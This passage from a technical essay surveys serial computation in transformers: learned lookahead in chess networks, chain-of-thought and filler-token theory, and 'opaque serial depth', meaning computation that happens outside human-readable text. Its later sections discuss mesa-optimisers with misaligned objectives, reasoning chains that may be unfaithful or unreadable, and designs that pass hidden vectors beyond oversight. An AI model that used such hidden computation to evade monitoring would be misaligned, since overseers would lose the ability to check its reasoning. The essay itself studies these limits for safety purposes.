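Like the TC0 limit, these theorems concern only exact answers to the hardest cases. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) conjectures that sequential decision problems are inherently serial, but acknowledges that a parallel method may still solve most practical cases, or come close enough. In the circuit construction, a single false input behind ten AND gates lowers the chance of the reward only from 1 to 1,023/1,024, so an approximate planner might miss the difference and lose almost no expected reward.

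Many practical problems also have a short effective horizon. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, all rewards more than 44 steps away together contribute less than 1% of the largest possible total. A model that updates the values of all states in parallel can therefore estimate them to within 1% of that total in 44 rounds, however many states there are, if it has room for them all.

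### How evaluation replaces lookahead

A chess player who judges positions accurately does not need to look as far ahead. A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so looking four half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means considering up to 810,000 lines. If the player can judge the positions after two half-moves as reliably as by searching two more, 900 lines are enough. With perfect judgment, the player could choose a move just by comparing the positions after each legal move.

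*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives examples of a network making long-range judgements. In one position, the weaker side can set up a fortress, a defence that the opponent cannot break. A program that relies on search may have to look very far ahead to confirm that every attack fails. The network evaluated the position as a draw and found the only move that holds the draw. In another position, it found a long king walk that grandmaster Nigel Short played in a famous game.

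This knowledge comes from computation done during training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex on a 9 × 9 board. Each tenfold increase in training computation replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search during play, until the program searched only a single position.

Training can replace search in many familiar situations, but probably not in every decision problem where the planner sees only part of the current state. For these problems, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concluded that even unlimited computation in advance most likely cannot produce an optimal policy that always runs in polynomial time and memory.

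### Strong chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could learn the results of search. They took 10 million human chess games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches, to score every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. They then trained transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores. The largest model had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It scored each legal move in a separate forward pass, and a simple program picked the move with the highest score.

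This model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required every move of the winning line. Stockfish, the engine that labelled its training data, solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorising positions cannot explain the result.

The rating needs two qualifications. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence comes from online blitz, where ratings run well above those in over-the-board play. Ruoss and colleagues also let Stockfish choose the move when the model's top five moves all had winning chances above 99%. The model gives nearly the same score to a mate in three and a mate in five, so without this help it could keep switching between winning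 plans and never finish the game.

Depth helped up to a point when Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The results are noisy, since the four-layer model did worse than the two-layer one. The deeper models were also narrower, which may have cancelled some of the benefit of extra layers.

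Adding a search program still made a large difference. The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates all moves in one pass, solved 88.6% of the same puzzles on its own and 99.6% with 400 steps of tree search. Tree search raised the score of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, from 56.1% to 95.6%.

### Lookahead inside Leela's network

Strong chess play alone does not show whether a network looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela's policy network without its search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and uses no causal mask.

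The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, hoping these required more than simple heuristics. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move internally before it chooses the knight's.

The researchers made small changes to each puzzle that misled Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the vector of one square at one layer from the altered puzzle into the original. In layer 10, copying the vector of the square where the third half-move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, leaving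 out the altered square and the square of the first move because both were expected to matter. Copying that square's vector reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention weight that links those squares had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. Other heads follow the legal moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's square lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. This suggests that the network also computes what the piece could do after it reaches that square.

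Finally, a simple classifier could read the third move's square from the network's vectors with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from an untrained network's vectors. Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela looks ahead in some complex positions. They did not test whether it compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The square of the fifth half-move mattered in most types of puzzle, while the signal for the seventh was weak but above that of an untrained network. Seven half-moves with 30 options each make about 22 billion lines. Leela's 64 vectors of 768 numbers hold only 49,152 numbers, so the network cannot store all those lines separately and must ignore or combine nearly all of them.

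Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the other line's first move, which is some evidence that Leela weighs alternatives. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves in parallel, along largely separate pathways.

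The mechanisms vary across positions, however. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, which happens in 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles but only 47% of the original collection. The head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Cruz says the evidence is not enough to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

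### When the network finds a move and rejects it

Leela can miss very short wins. In a position studied by Lin and colleagues, it assigned a probability of only 28.8% to a move that gave immediate checkmate and 35.8% to another move. They attribute the mistake to Leela giving too much weight to White's defensive needs.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, investigated such mistakes by feeding each layer's vectors directly into the stage that chooses a move. The network's playing rating rose from 1117 to 2268 over the last three layers. Earlier layers may look weaker than they are, because they can hold information in a form that the final stage cannot use.

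In some puzzles, a middle layer already favoured the right move, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the same signs of lookahead as in solved ones. The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. When they adjusted the vectors near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of lookahead.

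Training can make a network somewhat better at finding forced wins. Miłosz and colleagues had a newer Leela network play against itself, which raised its accuracy on mates in four, which take seven half-moves, from 77% to 81%. Training on puzzles alone improved the network's tactics more but lowered its rating by about 260 points, so tactical lookahead is only one part of playing well.

Stronger play may draw on deeper layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of different strengths. At higher skill settings, important computation moved to deeper layers, even though the weights stayed the same. The paper compares this to human players, who plan further ahead as they improve.

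### Does this count as internal optimisation?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. It calls a trained model that does this a mesa-optimiser. The paper warns that a mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training and may lead it to act competently but harmfully in new situations.

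They argue that training favours search when a model faces very varied situations. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of options. Let P be the optimisation that training can supply, N the number of situations that need different behaviour, x the optimisation that the model does while running, and f(x) the cost of training a model to do it. Each situation then receives

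(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and f(x) = 50x. With 10 situations, ready-made heuristics supply 100 bits per situation, and adding search lowers the total. With 100 situations, heuristics supply 10 bits per situation, while a model trained only to search supplies 20. Chess has far more positions than training could cover one by one, so Hubinger and colleagues thought a network without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play well.

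"Risks from Learned Optimization" also notes that limited computation caps x, the amount of optimisation the learned algorithm itself performs. Pressure to finish quickly favours heuristics worked out in training, while memory that carries results between steps favours search. The paper conjectures that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimiser. Even if true, this would offer little reassurance about transformers, because nothing in training ensures that a model finds the shallowest solution.

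*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) argues in more detail against expecting to find tree search in a transformer. Besides the cap on serial steps, it points out that listing every option takes too much computation. Each layer also has its own weights, so a model that needs the same evaluation routine at five successive depths has to learn it five times. Evaluating many candidates at once avoids this last problem, because a layer uses the same weights at every position.

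But NicholasKees and janus warn against looking only for tree search. A chess player may first notice a threat that every good move must answer, which eliminates most moves without examining them one by one. A network could search over threats or other abstract features in the same way, and a test that looks only for explicit candidate moves would miss it. A definition wide enough to include such cases, though, may exclude very little. The blog post *searching for searching for search* arrives at such a definition and calls it useless for identifying search in a network.

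The same post argues that a network with a fixed number of steps has to approximate open-ended search with a series of heuristics, so search and heuristics differ in degree. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* similarly distinguishes systems that assess particular options as they run from systems that have learned a mapping from inputs to solutions. On this view, Ruoss and colleagues' model mostly reproduces the results of searches Stockfish ran beforehand.

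Leela's mistakes support this view. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela gave the position after the right move a better chance of winning than the position after the move it chose. It evaluated each position in a separate forward pass. A network that reliably made the same comparison inside one pass would have chosen the right move.

The best argument that Leela does more than map positions to moves is that its choice of move depends on its representations of later moves, which a pure mapping would not need. This dependence occurs in positions where a weaker network's heuristics fail, and Leela appears to weigh at least two lines. A series of heuristics that proposes moves, follows their consequences and changes its choice accordingly is performing part of a search, even if it covers only a few half-moves.

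The chess studies therefore give good evidence of short lookahead and some evidence of comparison between lines. They give much less evidence of the other half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an internal objective that decides between the options. NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a part of the network that supplies the goal, which researchers could replace to make the rest of the network search for something else. None of the Leela studies reports finding such a part.

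## What do written intermediate steps add?

A model can chain far more steps than it has layers if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, because each new token starts another pass through every layer. In theory, a few tokens add almost nothing, while a polynomial number is enough to solve every problem in P. Filler tokens, which carry no results, let a model compute more in parallel but don't add serial steps. He et al. use this difference to argue that on some tasks with long enough inputs, no transformer can beat guessing without its written steps. Their results for small transformers mostly match the theory, but their tests of large models provide little evidence about depth.

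### How a written token extends the chain

A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer makes T + 1 passes, so its longest chain of dependent layers can grow from L to (T + 1)L. With 32 layers and 100 written tokens, the chain can be 3,232 layers long. However, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next.

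*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for the value of each gate. The information attached to each position specifies the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the inputs, the feed-forward layers compute the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token.

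To evaluate "x₂ and not x₁" for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model first writes 1 for "not x₁". It then reads this 1 together with x₂ and writes 1 for the whole expression. The last gate in a chain of a thousand needs no more layers than the first, because the value it depends on is already in the text.

This construction stores the circuit in the position information, which can differ for every input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) instead uses the same weights at every length. Its transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded moves and looks for the latest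 token that records a write there. The proof assumes saturated attention and a slightly generalised form of layer normalization.

| Written tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, including tracking five cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a path of one-way links joins two points |
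| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row is exact because an ordinary program can run polynomially many passes in polynomial time. A transformer probably still can't solve general planning problems with that many passes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited.

### Why log n tokens add so little

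Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that writes about log n tokens can solve only problems in L. Li and colleagues lower this limit to TC0 by showing that a circuit can try every possible chain of tokens in parallel. For each chain, the circuit checks all the tokens at once, testing whether the model would write each one given the input and the tokens before it. Only the chain the model writes passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it.

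If each token is 0 or 1, there are 2^T possible chains of T tokens. For T = c log₂ n this is n^c, so the circuit's size stays polynomial, and its depth stays constant. A larger vocabulary only raises the power of n. But ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^50 chains, so the argument doesn't imply that ten tokens are useless to a real model.

Extra layers are more efficient than extra tokens by this measure. About log n layers are enough to track the five cups, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that the number of written tokens must grow faster than log n unless TC0 = NC1. A layer updates a whole vector at every position, which can carry more information than the few bits a token passes on.

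Written steps also give a model more to learn from, which could by itself explain why they help. Li and colleagues tested this explanation with small transformers that had to track five objects. Some models wrote the intermediate arrangements and read them back, while others had to predict the same arrangements at the input positions but could not read them back. Only the models that read them back did well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five objects. On addition modulo 7, which can be computed in parallel, even shallow models did well at moderate lengths without reading anything back.

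### Why filler tokens add width but no depth

A filler token, such as a dot, does not depend on what the model has computed. A program can therefore append all the fillers at once, and the model processes them in a single pass. Each filler's position can hold a partial result that later positions read in higher layers, but that result is never fed back into layer 1. Adding polynomially many fillers makes the circuit that simulates the model polynomially larger but no deeper, so the model stays in TC0.

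Within TC0, fillers can still help. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used a task called 3SUM in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. The input is a list of digit strings, and the model has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. With fillers, the model can use each dot to add one pair of strings, and the next layer can look for a third string that brings the total to zero. Twelve strings have only 66 pairs, so this doesn't take many dots.

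A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved every test problem containing twelve strings when it had filler dots. Without them, it reached 66% accuracy, even though it had trained for five times as many passes through the data. When problems had six strings, the model could learn the task with or without the dots. To check whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained model except for its last attention layer and gave that layer fewer dots to read. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots.

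Fillers also help when the model needs the last input token to interpret the earlier ones. In a second task, the final token revealed how the researchers had scrambled all the earlier tokens, and the causal mask kept the earlier positions from using it. Filler positions after that token can attend to both it and the scrambled tokens. Accuracy was 93.6% with fillers, 78.7% without, and 95.1% with written steps.

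The models did not learn to use fillers easily. In the successful 3SUM runs, half the training examples contained written sums for all the pairs, and no sum depended on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained the models only on dots, accuracy was about 71%, no better than without fillers. When the written examples used serial reasoning, with each step depending on earlier ones, the models did not benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. Most reasoning in human text is serial, so ordinary training may teach a model little about using fillers.

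In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) found the same difficulty with parity. They call fillers "pause tokens". Their two-layer models with a causal mask dropped to chance accuracy by 100 bits. Without the mask, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and models with pause tokens did better still. But the models needed extra training targets at the pause tokens, namely whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. With the final answer as the only target, no model beat chance.

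### What fillers can add in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in TC0. Their proof writes a problem as a logical formula, such as "there are positions i, j and k whose strings add up to zero". For an input of length n, a formula with k variables takes n^k fillers, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula for every assignment.

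Nobody has proved that TC0 contains functions that transformers with logarithmic precision can't compute without filler tokens. London and Kanade do prove a gap at constant precision, where transformers can compute everything in AC0 with fillers but not without them. Their construction assigns one filler to each gate and each wire of a circuit and uses two transformer layers per circuit level. Circuits of size n^k, for some fixed k, can simulate any constant-precision transformer without fillers, but AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits. This version of the proof allows different weights for each input length.

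Filler tokens provably cannot replace depth at constant precision. For any number of layers, some deeper model can compute a function that the shallower one cannot, even with any polynomial number of fillers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the match between transformers with fillers and circuit classes hardly depends on attention type or vector width. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes fillers as extra workspace and repeated layers as extra serial depth.

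### The ceiling of a task

The TC0 limit concerns only worst cases. He and colleagues ask instead how often a shallow circuit can be right. They call the best possible accuracy the task's ceiling. For inputs x with correct answers y(x),

ceiling(d, s) = the highest probability that C(x) = y(x), over all circuits C with threshold gates, depth at most d and size at most n^s.

The constants d and s must be fixed before the input length is chosen, because otherwise a large enough lookup table would make the ceiling 1 at every length.

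Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for some d and s that depend on the model. The paper distinguishes three degrees of seriality by what happens as inputs grow.

| Degree | Accuracy of shallow circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently serial | Some input always goes wrong | Series from A5 in which, almost always, at most three rearrangements move anything |
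| Average-case serial | Stays below 1 by a fixed margin | Random series of any of the 120 rearrangements of five objects; ceiling 1/60 |
| Maximally serial | No better than guessing | Random series from A5; ceiling 1/60 |

In the first example, a circuit can find the few rearrangements that matter and multiply only those, so its accuracy is close to 1. In the second, it can count swaps to rule out half of the 120 possible results and guess among the other 60, but no such partial answer is available for A5.

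The A5 ceiling rests on TC0 ≠ NC1 and on a way of disguising inputs, which goes back to a 2013 paper by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than 1/60 on random series. To solve a particular series g₁, …, g_n, draw random rearrangements h₀, …, h_n and replace each g_i by h_{i−1}⁻¹ g_i h_i. When the circuit multiplies these, each h cancels against its neighbour's inverse, which leaves

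h₀⁻¹ (g₁ g₂ … g_n) h_n.

The disguised series is completely random, so the circuit's small advantage applies to it. Undoing h₀ and h_n turns the circuit's answer into a guess at the original product. A larger circuit can try many disguises in parallel and compare the guesses with a stored table of the errors the small circuit tends to make. This identifies the right product for every series at constant depth, which contradicts the conjecture. The proof needs a slightly stronger form of the conjecture than usual, in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. With the usual form, the proof establishes the ceiling only at infinitely many lengths.

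*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves an average-case limit for another task, chain identification. For any fixed depth, there is an input distribution on which a transformer's accuracy stays below 1 by a constant, even if it can write a constant number of intermediate steps. A one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing as many steps as it needs.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

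He and colleagues prove three theorems that apply to any transformer, however it was trained. The theorems don't depend on a conjecture; one is needed only to determine the ceiling of a task such as A5.

*Necessity* says that a model cannot exceed the ceiling if someone replaces its chain with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as dots or a copy of the question. The passes that wrote the original chain then have no influence on the answer, which comes only from a shallow process that produces the replacement, followed by one pass.

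*Depth* says that no shallow circuit can write chains like those of a model that beats the ceiling. If a shallow circuit's chains replace the model's, accuracy changes by at most the distance between the two distributions of chains, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of chains. By Necessity, accuracy with the circuit's chains is at most the ceiling, so the distance is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model with accuracy 0.9 on a task with ceiling 0.2, the distance is at least 0.7. No training method can therefore compress the reasoning for such a task into a constant number of tokens. *Depth* conjectures that A5 needs a chain of length at least proportional to n/log n.

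According to *Locality*, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the question and the finished chain, because the model produces the answer from them in one pass. The same reasoning applies to a second model that grades the chain in one pass. It can check every step in parallel if each follows easily from earlier ones, but if the chain skips from the question to the conclusion, the grader has to solve the problem itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly expect chains to be easier to interpret when the model does less serial computation between tokens.

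He and colleagues conclude from Locality that all the serial reasoning happens in the chain, but this is true only in the limit of long inputs, where the work of one pass counts as a constant. In an actual model, the last pass still runs through every layer and may do a substantial part of the reasoning. The theorems require the chain's content to carry the results, but the chain need not be readable or describe the computation faithfully.

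### Small transformers with and without a chain

The researchers trained small transformers on A5 and on groups with higher ceilings. Models that learned to write the running product after each element reached 1.000 accuracy on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced this chain of products with fillers, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the level of guessing (1/60, or 0.0167). Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chain, scoring 0.709 to 0.804 with it and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

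If a chain is necessary on A5, accuracy should drop like this without one, but the drop alone is weak evidence that depth is responsible. Models trained with a chain also fell to chance accuracy on two solvable groups of 60 elements, where a shallow circuit can compute every product. Training that always includes a chain doesn't push a model to learn to compute products without one.

Models trained to answer without written intermediate steps are a better test. Their training target at every position was the correct running product. On the group A5, accuracy collapsed at 16 elements for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models, while eight-layer models still reached 0.886 at 64.

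Training limits these models too. On one of the solvable groups, four-layer models got only a quarter of the products of 128 elements right, although the accuracy ceiling is 100%. They had learned the part of the product that can be found by simple counting, and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. When the final answer was the only training target, models learned nothing on any of the groups, not even how to add eight numbers modulo 60.

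In another experiment, four-layer models wrote shorter chains, with only every second, fourth or eighth product, and so on. Only the complete chain worked. Depth cannot explain why writing every second product failed, because each step then combines just two new elements, and models with the same number of layers could track about 30 in a single pass. He and colleagues present the result as evidence that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input, but a chain of every second product also grows with the input.

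### How many elements one pass can track

The researchers measured how far a single pass gets by recording the longest prefix over which a model without written intermediate steps had an accuracy of at least 0.9 at every position. On A5, this prefix was about 8 elements long with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. They report that its length levels off at a value set by the depth.

The data for eight layers are too limited to confirm that. The prefix cannot be longer than the input, so series of 64 elements cannot show a value of 110. The researchers also trained on series of 256, but excluded them from this comparison because even the models for ordinary addition had not trained long enough. That leaves only series of 128. The result of 110 is below the cap of 128, but longer inputs and more training might well raise it.

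The growth from four to eight layers is slower than exponential. The table extrapolates the growth between two and four layers at a constant rate and compares the result with a simple quadratic formula.

| Layers L | Measured prefix | Constant exponential rate | 2L² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| 8 | 110 | 422 | 128 |

The prefix doubled about once per layer up to four layers, then about once every two layers. Exponential growth is theoretically possible at every depth, because Merrill and Sabharwal's tree of merges doubles the length with every four additional layers. At 80 layers, their construction handles 262,144 elements, while the formula 2L², where L is the number of layers, gives 12,800.

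Three measurements are too few to show which pattern holds, especially since one is close to the longest usable input. The numbers also depend heavily on training. Merrill and Sabharwal fitted a line to results from their own trained models, and it gives only about 23 elements for six layers. That is fewer than these four-layer models tracked, although Merrill and Sabharwal used a stricter accuracy threshold.

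### Large models fail for other reasons

He and colleagues also gave the A5 task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object that turns from one named orientation to another, and listed the result of every relevant rotation from every orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. In a second condition, the researchers replaced the finished reasoning with the same number of filler tokens before asking for the answer. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

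| Task | 4 elements, chain | 4 elements, filler | 8 elements, chain | 8 elements, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Addition modulo 60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Other solvable group | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Counting marked items | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

Depth cannot have caused the failures at four elements, because four rotations take four lookups in a table that the prompt supplies, and these models have dozens of layers. The models also failed equally on the two solvable groups, whose ceiling is 1. Even on counting, which one attention layer can do, filler reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.17 at 16 elements.

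The researchers expected fillers to do little harm on the solvable groups and on counting, but they report that this was wrong. They point out that their theorems only limit how accurate a model can be without a chain, and do not predict how much accuracy it will lose on a task where that limit is 1. The models apparently worked through all three groups step by step and had no other method.

Accuracy with the chain also fell as the series grew, reaching 0.075 for Qwen3-32B on A5 with 12 elements. He and colleagues attribute this to the chain's limited length, citing the Depth theorem. But a 2,048-token chain allows about 170 tokens for each of the 12 elements, and accuracy fell at least as steeply on the solvable groups.

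### Mathematics problems have no known ceiling

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.60. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and by 0.69 on AIME 2025, two editions of a harder competition. The paper treats the remaining accuracy as the share of problems a model can solve without serial computation.

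The theorems do not support that reading. They set a ceiling on accuracy without the chain, but actual accuracy can be far below it, as it was for Qwen3 on addition modulo 60. On MATH-500, the models kept between 0.13 and 0.33, with the largest keeping the most. A ceiling for the whole benchmark would have to be at least as high as the best of these scores, so the lower scores must fall below it. It is also unclear what a ceiling would mean for a fixed list of 500 problems, since a lookup table could answer every one. The large losses show that these models rely on their chains, but do not establish whether the problems are serial.

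Cutting the chain short shows more directly where the answer appears. With only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain kept, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of AIME 2024 problems. The kept part already contained the correct answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The model could rarely finish the remaining work in one pass.

Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy to the level of an empty chain. He and colleagues explain the second result by saying that restoring the order of the tokens would take serial work. This explanation is doubtful because they also construct two models that write identical chains, and after a token shuffle one still answers perfectly while the other drops to guessing. The loss may therefore come from how a model reads a scrambled chain, even if a shallow circuit could still find the answer in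 it.

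## How much unwritten serial computation do current models have, and how much do they use?

An open-weight language model can carry out at most about 17,000 simple operations in a row between one written token and the next, and this limit has risen slowly. What models can do without writing anything down has grown much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answers about half of the questions that take people three minutes this way, and GPT-6 Astra can probably answer questions that take people considerably longer. Part of this growth comes from knowledge and parallel work, which do not need a longer chain of steps. Some newer designs remove the limit by passing hidden vectors instead of text from one forward pass to the next.

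### The longest path between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through anything a person can read. Their toy network of depth 9 can serve as an example. Suppose a program runs it three times and feeds each result into the next run:

input → run 1 → first result → run 2 → second result → run 3 → output

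The whole chain of serial computation is 27 gates long, whether or not people can read the intermediate results. If they can read both, the longest unreadable stretch is a single run of 9 gates. If they can read only the first, it is 18 gates, and if they can read neither, it is all 27.

In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. Each new token depends on the earlier ones through one forward pass, so the opaque depth is that of a single pass, however many passes the model makes. Formally, let f_u be the function that computes a readable point u from the readable points before it. Then

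opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all u,

where Depth(f) is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes f. The circuit's size may grow at most polynomially with the number of weights, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make every model shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is too hard in practice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the model's own operations into a circuit and use its depth as an upper bound.

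| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times its opaque depth. Input length has even less effect, since doubling it adds 20 gates to the largest model's opaque depth.

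Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates such bounds in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones above because it misses some ways to combine operations. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than dense models, which use all of them. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active weights and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the first model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which may explain most of the difference.

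Google's next generation of models shows the opposite pattern. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the same program in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and got upper bounds of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. The two bounds could be loose by different amounts.

### Which text counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or by looking at how the model learned to write the text. Training on human writing tends to keep text understandable, but rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage this. Both approaches involve judgement, and the first requires a finished model.

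In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues proposed a version that developers can calculate before training starts. In this version, NLS depth, a model's output counts as a readable point under three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nearly all the tokens it can output got their meaning this way, so developers have not added hidden vectors or invented tokens.
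- Developers have not changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data.

The drawback of deciding in advance is that NLS depth does not reflect later changes to the text. If reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same. NLS depth therefore measures how much computation fits between tokens, and people have to check separately whether the tokens make sense.

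For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and S tokens of text, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles this total, while doubling the vector length adds only 320 and doubling the number of tokens adds only 80.

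No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. In open models, NLS depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active weights, so a model with 16 times as many active weights has about twice the NLS depth. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year and developers divide it between model size and data as before, NLS depth will increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

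### Designs that lengthen the unwritten chain

Changing a model's design can increase its opaque depth far more than years of ordinary scaling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how opaque depth grows for several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the vectors, and K the number of reasoning steps that produce no text.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most like |
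|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Hidden vectors fed back for K steps | K × L(log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of hidden vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In the third design, the model feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token at the end of each pass. Meta's experimental COCONUT model works this way, and 1,000 such steps would give it 1,000 times the opaque depth of one pass. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can also carry up to 65,536 bits from one step to the next, compared with about 17 for a written token.

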